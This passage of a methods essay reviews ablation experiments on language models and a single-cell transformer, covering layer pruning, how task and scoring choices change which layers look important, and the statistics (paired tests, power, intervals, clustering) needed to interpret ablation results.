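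| Model | Heads in the group | Gain destroyed by ablating the group | Median, matched by layer | Median, matched by number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

(A figure above 100% means that the second half became harder to predict than the first.)

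In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. The layer-matched sets therefore had to reuse 222 of the group's heads, which probably explains why removing them did almost as much damage. The sets matched only by number contained none of the group's heads, and removing them did very little damage, but they also came from a different mix of layers. In GPT-Neo, removing almost any 32 heads ruins copying, so the experiment provides little evidence about the chosen ones, and Wang treats that model as a caveat.

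Even in GPT-2 small, the control does not show that the group is used only for copying, because ablating the group also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats.

### Heads whose removal changed nothing

Random controls can also make a null result look more meaningful than it is. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, tested a common claim about Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes in order of activity. Researchers have used its attention weights to infer which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then ablated the highest-ranked heads.

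The score measured how well attention from a gene predicted which other genes would change when experimenters suppressed that gene in real cells. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kendiukhov averaged it over 280 suppressed genes:

| Heads ablated | Score | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | 0.701 | 0.10 |
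| 20 random heads | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |

Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads are less important to the model than random heads. The null result counts against the idea that a few heads hold the regulatory information, but the comparison with random heads is much weaker than its p-value suggests. The p-value comes from 280 genes and one set of 20 random heads, so it shows that this set matters a little, not that random sets usually do. Ablating 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002, and in an earlier run, only one of three random sets had a significant effect.

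The depth of the heads may explain the rest. The intact model's score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for the attention in layer 13, so the ablation experiments probably used that layer's attention to compute the score. Removing anything from a later layer cannot change attention in layer 13. Ablating every head in layer 14 did not change the score at all, and neither did zeroing the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, which come after layer 13's attention. The heads that best match the database tend to be in late layers, so many of them may have been unable to affect the score, whereas most heads drawn at random from all 18 layers would have been early enough to affect it.

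Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect inside the model, and found that disrupting regulatory heads changed its final output 23 times as much as disrupting random heads. But late heads can change the final output without affecting layer 13, so random sets with the same number of heads in each layer would be a fairer comparison. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control. Nobody has shown that this test would detect a regulatory mechanism if the model had one.

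## How the choice of task and metric changes which layers look important

Kendiukhov's score probably could not detect the loss of late heads. Scores for language models can also miss what late layers do, for reasons that are harder to spot. Researchers disagree about whether the deep layers of these models do much, and a lot of the disagreement comes from how they tested, so adding more questions of the same kind would not settle it.

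### The claim that deep layers do little

In 2024, two groups reported that they could delete a quarter or more of a language model's layers, mostly deep ones, with little loss on some standard tests. Both were working on pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it cheaper to run. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by its block influence:

BI = 1 − E[cos(h(l), h(l+1))]

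Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vector that enters layer l and the vector that leaves it, and the average runs over positions in a set of texts. A layer with a low score barely changes the vector's direction. Deleting the nine lowest-scoring of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, without further training, reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option knowledge questions, only from 45.4% to 44.0%.

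Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B kept most of its MMLU score until they had removed 40 to 50% of its layers, when the score fell to chance. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gave a similar result. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B and about 20% for the Qwen models.

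Healing lets the remaining layers adapt through fine-tuning, so a healed model is not strictly an ablated one. When blocks were chosen by similarity, healing changed MMLU scores only modestly. It mattered much more for a simpler method that deletes the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, that method quickly reduced Llama-2-70B's score to near chance.

Both papers also include tests on which pruning did a lot of damage. These are some of Men and colleagues' scores for Llama-2-7B:

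| Test | What the model has to do | Intact | Without nine layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four options | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum | Write a short summary of a news article | 19.4 | 0.7 |

In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2% to 43.4%. A researcher who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the nine layers did nothing.

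Block influence can miss the same damage, because a small change in a vector's direction may change the model's answer. Suppose a vector of length 100 has the value −3 on one coordinate, and the model's next word depends on whether that coordinate is positive. A layer that adds 5 to that coordinate changes the word, but its block influence on that input is only about 0.001.

Men and colleagues acknowledge that deleting layers harms generated text more than multiple-choice answers, and suggest that errors accumulate during generation. The harm varied between models. With about a quarter of the network removed, Llama-2-13B's XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6, while the score of Mamba, a state-space model, fell only from 15.0 to 14.0.

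Gromov and colleagues found that the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as they removed more layers, even after healing. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning. They concluded that shallow layers probably store knowledge and deeper ones help with reasoning. To test whether the length of the answers explained the falling scores, they had the pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its score still stayed fairly flat. However, the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% without written reasoning, so the score had less room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing.

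### The same questions scored three ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the questions fixed and changed the scoring. They removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each damaged model on MMLU:

| Scoring | How the experimenter gets the answer | Layers whose removal does substantial harm |
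|---|---|---|
| Option likelihood | Compare the probabilities of the options | The earliest |
| Continuation likelihood | Compare how probable each answer is as a continuation of the text | The earliest |
| Generation | Let the model write until it gives a final answer | Middle and deep layers as well |

They conclude that likelihood scores substantially underestimate how fragile a pruned model is. They report no uncertainty intervals, random seeds or numbers of questions, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little, but the broad contrast appears in both models.

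Since the questions are the same, the contrast must come from the scoring and any accompanying changes to the prompt. Song and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the network. But generation could make deep layers look important even if they did no reasoning.

Suppose the correct answer is B. The intact model gives B a probability of 60% and each of the other three letters 10%. After a late layer is removed, B has 4%, the other letters have 1% each, and most of the remaining 93% goes to an irrelevant word. The answer is still correct under option likelihood, because B is more probable than A, C or D. But if the model has to write its own answer, it will usually fail. A layer that only helps turn a known answer into a well-formed reply would therefore look unimportant under option likelihood, even though it would look essential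 when the model writes its own answer.

Answer length matters too, because errors can accumulate over a written answer but not over a single token. Scores on generated answers can also fall further, since a model that writes nonsense scores near zero instead of the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The better method depends on the claim being tested. Anyone planning to deploy a pruned chatbot should test the text it generates. For finding out whether a layer stores facts, comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to the answer options may be more informative, because a model can fail to write the answer even if it still stores the fact.

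### When the task and the scoring change together

Song and colleagues also compared tasks, namely key-value retrieval, in which the model must find the value that belongs with a given key, and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

| Task and model | Scoring | Where the large drops occur | Largest reported drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Option likelihood | Early layers | 30, or 50 on a second accuracy measure |
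| Key-value retrieval, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Option likelihood | First few layers | 80 |
| Key-value retrieval, LLaMA-1-7B | Option likelihood | First two layers, with smaller drops in some middle ones | 60 |
| MathQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Option likelihood | Early and middle layers | 6, or 8 on the second measure |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Generation | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 |
| GSM8K, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Generation | Early and middle layers | 60 or more |

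They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The comparison can't establish this, because they scored the retrieval tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. MathQA is the closest thing to a control, since it combines maths with likelihood scoring. No single removal lowered the MathQA score by more than 8 points, which suggests the scoring method matters a good deal, although MathQA and GSM8K also differ in difficulty and chance level.

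The GSM8K results don't fit "deep layers reason" very well either. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so layer 6 is early. Layer 35 is the last, which Gromov and colleagues had already warned against deleting. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues themselves place the greatest sensitivity in the early and middle layers. (Layer 23 of Qwen3-8B has no special connection to layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, which is a different network.)

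The information in the prompt also changes how much layers matter. When Song and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.1-8B relevant evidence along with science test questions, removing layers did less harm, and the difference was largest for middle and deep layers.

### Which abilities fail

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, looked more closely at the errors. Several of them, including Nepal, had also worked on the study of layer 23. They skipped single layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (a set of programming problems) and XSum, which all require written answers.

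Removing some layers sharply lowered the maths and programming scores, but XSum scores fell only where the removal damaged the model's writing in general. So whether a missing layer affects generated answers depends partly on what the model has to write. The collapse on XSum that Men and colleagues reported came from removing nine layers at once, so the two results don't conflict.

Repetitive or rambling text doesn't explain most of the sharp drops in task scores. Removing layers near those that mattered most for maths and programming left Qwen's and Llama's writing largely intact. Without layer 24, Mistral rambled after giving a valid answer, but its task scores did not fall.

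Shrestha and colleagues then tested the models on 200 arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6", checking whether the right digit was the most probable next token. In Llama, removing layers near the middle caused substantial drops in accuracy. Each answer was a single token, so long answers can't explain the drops. This is good evidence that some middle layers matter for arithmetic itself, and it shows that likelihood-based tests can detect such layers when the questions require them.

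The errors also weaken the case for Nepal and colleagues' claim that layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B is a reasoning layer. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting deep layers from Qwen often led to simple arithmetic mistakes, like those in the answers Nepal and colleagues print. But removing layer 23 also sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in the code Qwen wrote, so "arithmetic layer" looks too narrow a description. The layer may support several precise operations that maths and programming both need, or something more general that both depend on.

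Fine-tuning repaired only some of the damage. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy on the arithmetic test fell from 72.5% to 29%. Training the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones raised it to 51.1%. For one pruned Llama, similar training restored about 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required generating text. Unfamiliar input to the remaining layers therefore probably does not explain all of the losses, although longer training might recover more.

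### Two ways of choosing layers to remove

If importance depends on the test, then different tests should select different layers for removal. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tried this on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each model, they looked for the set S of seven or nine layers whose removal did the least harm:

S* = argmin L(D; model without S)

where L is a measure of harm and D is the calibration set, the inputs used to choose the layers. They used two combinations of L and D. One was perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The other was a margin, roughly how strongly the model prefers the right option to the wrong ones, on multiple-choice questions about common sense. They ran seven search methods for each combination, with 64 calibration examples and one random seed.

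Perplexity mostly selected runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network. The margin selected layers that were more spread out. The table shows Qwen3-8B without nine layers, chosen by the simplest search, which removes the layers that do the least harm one at a time:

| Qwen3-8B | Average perplexity on three texts | Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
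| Intact | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers chosen by perplexity | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers chosen by margin | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two pruned models have nearly the same accuracy, though one can hardly predict ordinary text. This is an extreme case of what happened with Llama-2-7B and MMLU.

Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the calibration choices and is not intrinsic to the model. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion, partly because they changed the measure and the data together, as they acknowledge. Either change could explain the difference in redundancy. Measuring perplexity on the common-sense questions, and the margin on C4 between the true next sentence and a wrong one, would separate the two effects.

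The selected layers could also differ because many sets of layers are about equally good. With the simplest search, choosing layers by margin gave higher accuracy than choosing them by perplexity in three of the six settings and lower accuracy in the other three. Changing the calibration choices shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing only the search method shifted it by up to 7.5. If many sets do similar damage, another 64 examples of the same kind might also select different layers. Repeating the selection on fresh samples would show how much of the difference in selected layers is due to chance, though the large gap in perplexity is very unlikely to be.

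Kim and colleagues also report that perplexity and accuracy rank the search methods differently. The rank correlations range from −0.78 to +0.78. Each rests on seven points, one per method, and fewer of these are independent because some methods chose identical layers. With seven unrelated pairs, chance would produce a correlation of about 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The paper rightly calls these results general trends.

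### Does redundancy belong to the model?

Kim and colleagues distinguish two views. On the structural view, some layers are redundant because of how the model is built and trained, so different tests should mostly identify the same ones. On the functional view, a layer is redundant only for a particular measure and set of inputs.

Three studies support the structural view. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a layer changes the computations of all later layers, and found that layers in the second half of the network depended very little on one another. It also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one trained separately. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found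 underused depth in Qwen2.5 models across several sizes, kinds of training and levels of task difficulty, although its measures were somewhat unstable. Nepal and colleagues found that the layers critical for maths stay the same after post-training.

The most thorough evidence for stable redundancy comes from outside language. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and 3D scenes from photographs. They removed every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 in total, and measured the harm with seven metrics on four datasets. The same two regions were removable each time, a broad one early in the network and a narrower one late. The layers they chose to remove using two datasets were also good choices for the other two. But all seven metrics measure scene reconstruction, so switching between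 them changes the task much less than switching from multiple-choice questions to writing code. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that redundancy is independent of the data or the objective.

The best argument for the functional view is that "this layer is redundant" has no definite meaning without a specified score and population. Song and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the score can matter, because they score the same MMLU questions in three ways. Shrestha and colleagues show that the task matters even when the model always generates its answers.

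The views are compatible if the structural claim is about how far a result generalizes. A researcher could rank a model's layers by ablation effect on many tasks and measures, then check how well the rankings agree. In language models, the rankings would probably agree about the first layers, whose removal is very harmful on nearly every test, and agree less about the middle and deep layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found nearly all layers important for predicting the current token, so late layers can be useful even if they depend only weakly on each other.

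### Why removal can cost more with depth

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, report almost the opposite of the 2024 claim. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity on C4. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the other layers, removing a deeper one raised perplexity more, so they describe the shallower layers as more redundant and the deeper ones as more important. Two models they trained themselves showed the same pattern.

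The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. Perplexity depends on the probability of every token in a text, so it reflects small improvements that late layers make to those probabilities. An MMLU score changes only when the model ranks a different option highest. Gromov and colleagues' results fit this, since the loss on C4 rose steadily while MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

The metric alone can't explain all the differences in which layers look important. Kim and colleagues also used perplexity on C4, and found that removing middle and later layers did the least harm in 8-billion-parameter models. They removed several layers at once, which is a different test from removing one, but Men and colleagues removed single layers from two 7-billion-parameter models and also found the least harm in the middle and later layers.

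It is unclear from theory whether removing an early or a late layer should do more harm. Gromov and colleagues argue that removing an early layer should do more because every later layer receives altered input. But removing an early layer also leaves more layers that can compensate. Which effect is larger may depend on the number of layers, the size of the model or its training. A useful next step would be to remove single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B and measure perplexity on the same C4 passages. If the pattern still reversed between the two models, neither the text nor the metric could be the cause.

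### Choosing test items on purpose

A researcher can guard against this kind of bias by first naming the population that the claim is about. "Maths problems" is too vague. "Grade-school word problems in English, with written answers" is specific enough to sample from. The next step is to divide the population into groups, or strata, by whatever might change the ablation effect, such as the type of task, the answer format and the difficulty. The overall effect is then

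Δ = Σ wₖ Δₖ

where Δₖ is the effect in stratum k and wₖ is that stratum's share of the population. The shares can decide which layer looks more important. Take two invented layers, with effects in percentage points:

| Layer removed | Option-scored questions | Generated answers | Average if 90% are option-scored | Average if 50% are option-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −12 | −10 | −11.8 | −11.0 |
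| Late | −1 | −40 | −4.9 | −20.5 |

The early layer looks more than twice as important in one mix, and the late layer looks nearly twice as important in the other. Both averages are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the late layer matters almost only for generated answers. Researchers should therefore report every stratum, the intact model's score and the chance level. Each stratum also needs enough items to keep sampling error small.

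Task and format should vary separately, so that the effect of one doesn't pass for the effect of the other. For layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, a reasonable design would be:

| What the item requires | Answer in one token | Answer written out |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Choose an option | Answer in a sentence |
| Arithmetic | Give the digit for (7 + 5) − 6 | Work through a long sum |
| Inference without numbers | Name a relative after reading a family story | Explain each step to the answer |
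| Matching brackets | Predict the next bracket | Write a short program |

Each cell should include easy and hard items, and the intact model should score well above chance and below the ceiling. For inference, the experimenter can set the difficulty by changing the number of steps. Researchers sometimes filter items, such as chess puzzles, by how a model performs on them. This changes the population of items, so the description of that population should mention the filtering.

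It also helps to keep one type of task out of the analysis until the end. If a researcher concludes from the arithmetic and bracket items that layer 23 supports precise symbol handling, a held-out task such as sorting a list of letters would test that idea, whereas more arithmetic would mostly test whether the original drop recurs.

The claim should then cover only the strata that the researcher sampled. The existing results support the claim that skipping layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B sharply lowers scores on GSM8K and MATH500 and leads to more bracket errors in code. The bracket errors are already evidence against calling it a reasoning layer, which would require a large drop on inference without numbers, in both answer formats, and much smaller drops on knowledge, arithmetic and brackets.

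## How many test items an ablation result needs

The number of items that each stratum needs depends on the size of the effect and on how many answers the ablation changes.

### One effect from fifty questions

Suppose a researcher asks an intact model and its ablated version the same 50 questions:

| | Ablated model right | Ablated model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model right | 32 | 8 |
| Intact model wrong | 3 | 7 |

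The ablated model loses 8 answers and gains 3, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. To find out how far chance could have moved this result, give each question a difference d of −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 for no change. The estimated effect is the average of these, −0.10. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect, is

SE = √(Var(d)/n)

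Here Var(d) is 11/50 − 0.10², or 0.21, and the standard error is √(0.21/50), or 6.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −23 to +3 points. If the researcher repeated the experiment with many new sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true effect. This interval includes both a large loss and a slight improvement, so 50 questions are too few to show that the component helps. With 500 questions in the same proportions (80 lost, 30 gained), the interval is about −14 to −6 points.

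Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these question-by-question differences. The alternative is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. The variances then add up to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.37, and the standard error is 8.6 points instead of 6.5. A paired comparison is sharper because

Var(d) = Var(intact) + Var(ablated) − 2 Cov(intact, ablated)

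Questions that are hard for the intact model tend to be hard for the ablated one too, so the covariance between their scores is usually positive, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels in the difference between the scores. Without pairing, the researcher would need 76% more questions for the same precision.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a larger saving in 40 comparisons between public language models, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. (Kotawala attributes that formula to Miller, but Miller's own formula assumes a paired analysis.) A model and its ablated version usually agree on more answers than two different models do, so pairing should help ablation studies even more. Pairing requires no extra runs, but the researcher has to save both models' results on each question. Readers can't recover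 these from a published table that gives only the two accuracies.

### Counting only the answers that change

McNemar's test excludes the 39 questions on which nothing changed. If the ablation is as likely to fix an answer as to break one, the 11 changes are like 11 coin tosses. The chance of three or fewer heads is 232/2,048, or 11.3%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.23.

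This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but the exact version did so only 2% of the time on average, which means it also misses real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.23 to 0.15. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. The choice matters less with 500 items, because Kotawala found every version's false-alarm rate was within about one percentage point of 5%.

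### How small a drop the test can detect

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of items needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p/δ²

where δ is the true effect and p is the share of items whose outcome changes in either direction. To detect a 5-point drop when 15% of items change, a researcher needs 7.85 × 0.15/0.05², or about 470 items.

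| True drop | Items needed if 15% change | Items needed if 30% change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 240 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |

If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates this for two ways of choosing frames from a video. The two methods gave different results on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. If they had disagreed less often, the test could have detected a smaller difference, or the same difference with fewer questions.

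If an ablation changes 15% of answers and the true drop in accuracy is 5 points, a test with 50 questions would show a significant drop about 15% of the time. The measured drop would have to be at least 11 points to be significant, so a study this small that finds a significant drop will report more than twice the true one.

With 1,000 word problems, Nepal and colleagues could reliably detect a drop of about 3.4 points if 15% of answers changed. That is ample for layer 23, where the score collapsed, but a measured effect of one or two points is not enough to show that another layer is idle. Detecting a 5-point drop on each of the eight kinds of question proposed above for layer 23 would take about 3,800 questions in all. Detecting a 5-point difference between the drops on two kinds would take about 940 questions of each kind, because both drops have sampling error.

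If a model picks its words partly at random, some answers will change between runs even without an ablation. Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question. In one hypothetical case with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but the ten answers still count as one question. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and may increase the variance between questions. When the answer is a single token, scoring its probability avoids the randomness, but as the MMLU results showed, a change of scoring can also change which layers look important.

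### Scores of zero

An ablated model may get every question wrong. The usual standard error of an accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is zero when a is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a model that is right 5% of the time has an 8% chance of missing all 50 questions. The highest accuracy that leaves at least a 5% chance of no correct answers satisfies

(1 − a)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives a = 5.8%. A handy approximation is 3/n. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative designed for proportions, has an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84) when the score is zero. For 50 questions that is 7.1%, slightly higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval.

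Bootstrapping doesn't help when every observed score is zero. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed items, with replacement, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. If all the scores are zero, every new sample is too, so the spread is zero. Huang reports a bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for GPT-2 small, which got none of 200 arithmetic questions right. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 1.9%. The zero-width interval doesn't affect Huang's conclusions about heads, which use log-probabilities.

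The same mistake is easy to make when an ablation changes no answers. If a model gets the same ten questions right with and without a layer, the paired interval has zero width. But an ablation that breaks 26% of such answers would still have a 5% chance of breaking none of those ten.

### "No significant drop" is not "no function"

A p-value of 0.23 means only that the data don't rule out zero effect. In the 50-question example, they don't rule out a 20-point drop either. A researcher who claims that a component makes no meaningful difference has to show that a difference large enough to matter is unlikely.

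An equivalence test can show that an ablation has no meaningful effect. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop at least that large and one to rule out a gain at least that large. Both tests do so at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margin.

Suppose an ablation loses 3 answers out of 50 and gains 3, so the measured effect is zero. The 90% interval is −8 to +8 points, which is too wide to show that the effect is smaller than 5 points. With 500 questions and 30 changes each way, the interval is −2.5 to +2.5 points, and the researcher can say that the effect on this kind of question is smaller than 5 points. If 15% of answers change and the true effect is zero, a study needs about 510 questions to have an 80% chance of showing this.

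The result can depend on the margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) applied the test to ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route tokens to sub-networks. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss (about 0.6 in perplexity), and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which the test would succeed, which would be 8 points for the ablation that changed three answers each way. The same paper notes that large samples have the opposite problem, since with more than 11,000 paired trials even an effect too small to matter will be statistically significant.

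Researchers can also misread a non-significant result as evidence that a component is specific to one task. Suppose that removing a component loses 12 of 50 maths answers and gains 2, while on 50 trivia questions it loses 8 and gains 3. The maths drop is significant (p = 0.013) and the trivia drop is not (p = 0.23), so the component may seem specific to maths. But the maths drop is only 10 points larger than the trivia drop, and the 95% interval for that difference, about −9 to +29, includes zero. To claim specificity, the researcher has to test the difference directly.

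Even a narrow interval around zero doesn't rule out compensation by other components or an effect on other tasks.

### When the normal approximation fails

The confidence intervals for the effect in the 50-question example assume that an average over many questions follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem guarantees this only as the number of independent questions approaches infinity. Miller relies on the theorem and considers bootstrapping unnecessary except for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

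Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal intervals are unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Normal and bootstrap intervals both did worse on smaller sets. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size.

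Their simplest Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the probability distribution for the accuracy is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 correct out of 50, it reaches up to about 7%. They also provide code for the more elaborate Bayesian models needed for comparisons on the same questions and for questions that come in groups. In both cases, only the Bayesian methods performed well on small sets.

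That comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian methods. In the main simulations they assume the same distribution of accuracies that generated the data, so they are right on average almost by construction. The extra simulations with other distributions are a better test, and in those the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. The paired simulations also don't resemble ablation much, because only about 2% of the simulated pairs had an underlying correlation above 0.9, whereas a model with one head removed will often give nearly the same answers as before.

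Normal intervals can mislead when few answers change. Suppose an ablation loses 4 correct answers out of 50 and gains none. The 95% normal interval for the change in accuracy is −15.5 to −0.5 percentage points, which excludes zero. But if losses and gains were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. The same problem would remain with 1,000 questions if only those four answers changed, so the number of changed answers matters as well as the size of the test set.

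Both papers treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, and both recommend error bars, paired comparisons and adjustments for groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands of independent questions. They disagree with Miller about smaller sets like HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems and for which Miller gives a normal interval. They object that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use. Their advice seems right for ablation studies with fewer than a few hundred items, since a mid-p test and a Bayesian interval take seconds to compute.

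### Questions that come in groups

All the sample sizes so far assume independent items. Ten questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add the products of the deviations of every pair of items in the same group:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ over groups Σ over i, j in the group (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

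If items in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a set of 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. This roughly threefold increase is equivalent to losing about eight ninths of the questions.

When planning a study, researchers can multiply the required number of items by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average group size and r is the correlation between differences within a group. Even a small r matters if the groups are large. Kotawala compared two leading models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With r = 0.036 and about 859 questions per subject, the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621. This correction makes sense if the 14 subjects represent a wider range. If the claim is only about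 those 14, the subjects are strata, and researchers can report each one separately.

Ablation studies often use prompts made from templates, and then the templates are groups. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied an early stage of training at which Pythia models prefer the wrong name in prompts like the one about Mary and John. They selected heads that push the models towards the wrong name and replaced their outputs with averages from other prompts. The test set contained 192 items, each a pair of names, but only three or four sentence templates. They calculated intervals by resampling the items alone, and again by resampling the templates first and then the items within them. These are the changes, in logits, in how far the right name leads its strongest rival:

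| Model | Change | Interval, resampling items | Interval, resampling templates and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, separately trained | +0.115 | 0.047 to 0.184 | −0.072 to 0.292 |
| Pythia-160M, official | +0.501 | 0.346 to 0.655 | 0.209 to 0.846 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.226 | 0.146 to 0.309 | 0.103 to 0.345 |
| Pythia-1B | +0.139 | 0.069 to 0.208 | −0.064 to 0.404 |

Two of the four effects are no longer clearly above zero. Adding templates would help much more than adding names to the existing ones. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, since three or four templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. The acronym prompts of García-Carrasco and colleagues all followed one template, so no calculation on them could show how much the result depends on the wording.

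McNemar's test needs the same care. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compared 500 pairs of runs per model, five for each of 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. For an ablation, a researcher can likewise count how many templates or passages gained and lost, instead of counting questions.

### Perplexity and documents

Tokens in the same document are not independent, so a million tokens are a smaller sample than they seem. If an ablation makes a model worse at predicting a character's name, the model will predict that name badly each time it recurs. Suppose the correlation between the loss changes of two tokens in the same document is 0.02. In a document of 256 tokens, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.02, or 6.1, so the tokens give about as much information as 42 independent ones.

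The solution is to resample whole documents. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *GatedV*, do this to compare two designs of a small language model, and the same steps work for an ablation:

1. For each document i, record the total loss of both models and the number of tokens nᵢ, and let Dᵢ be the second model's total loss minus the first's.
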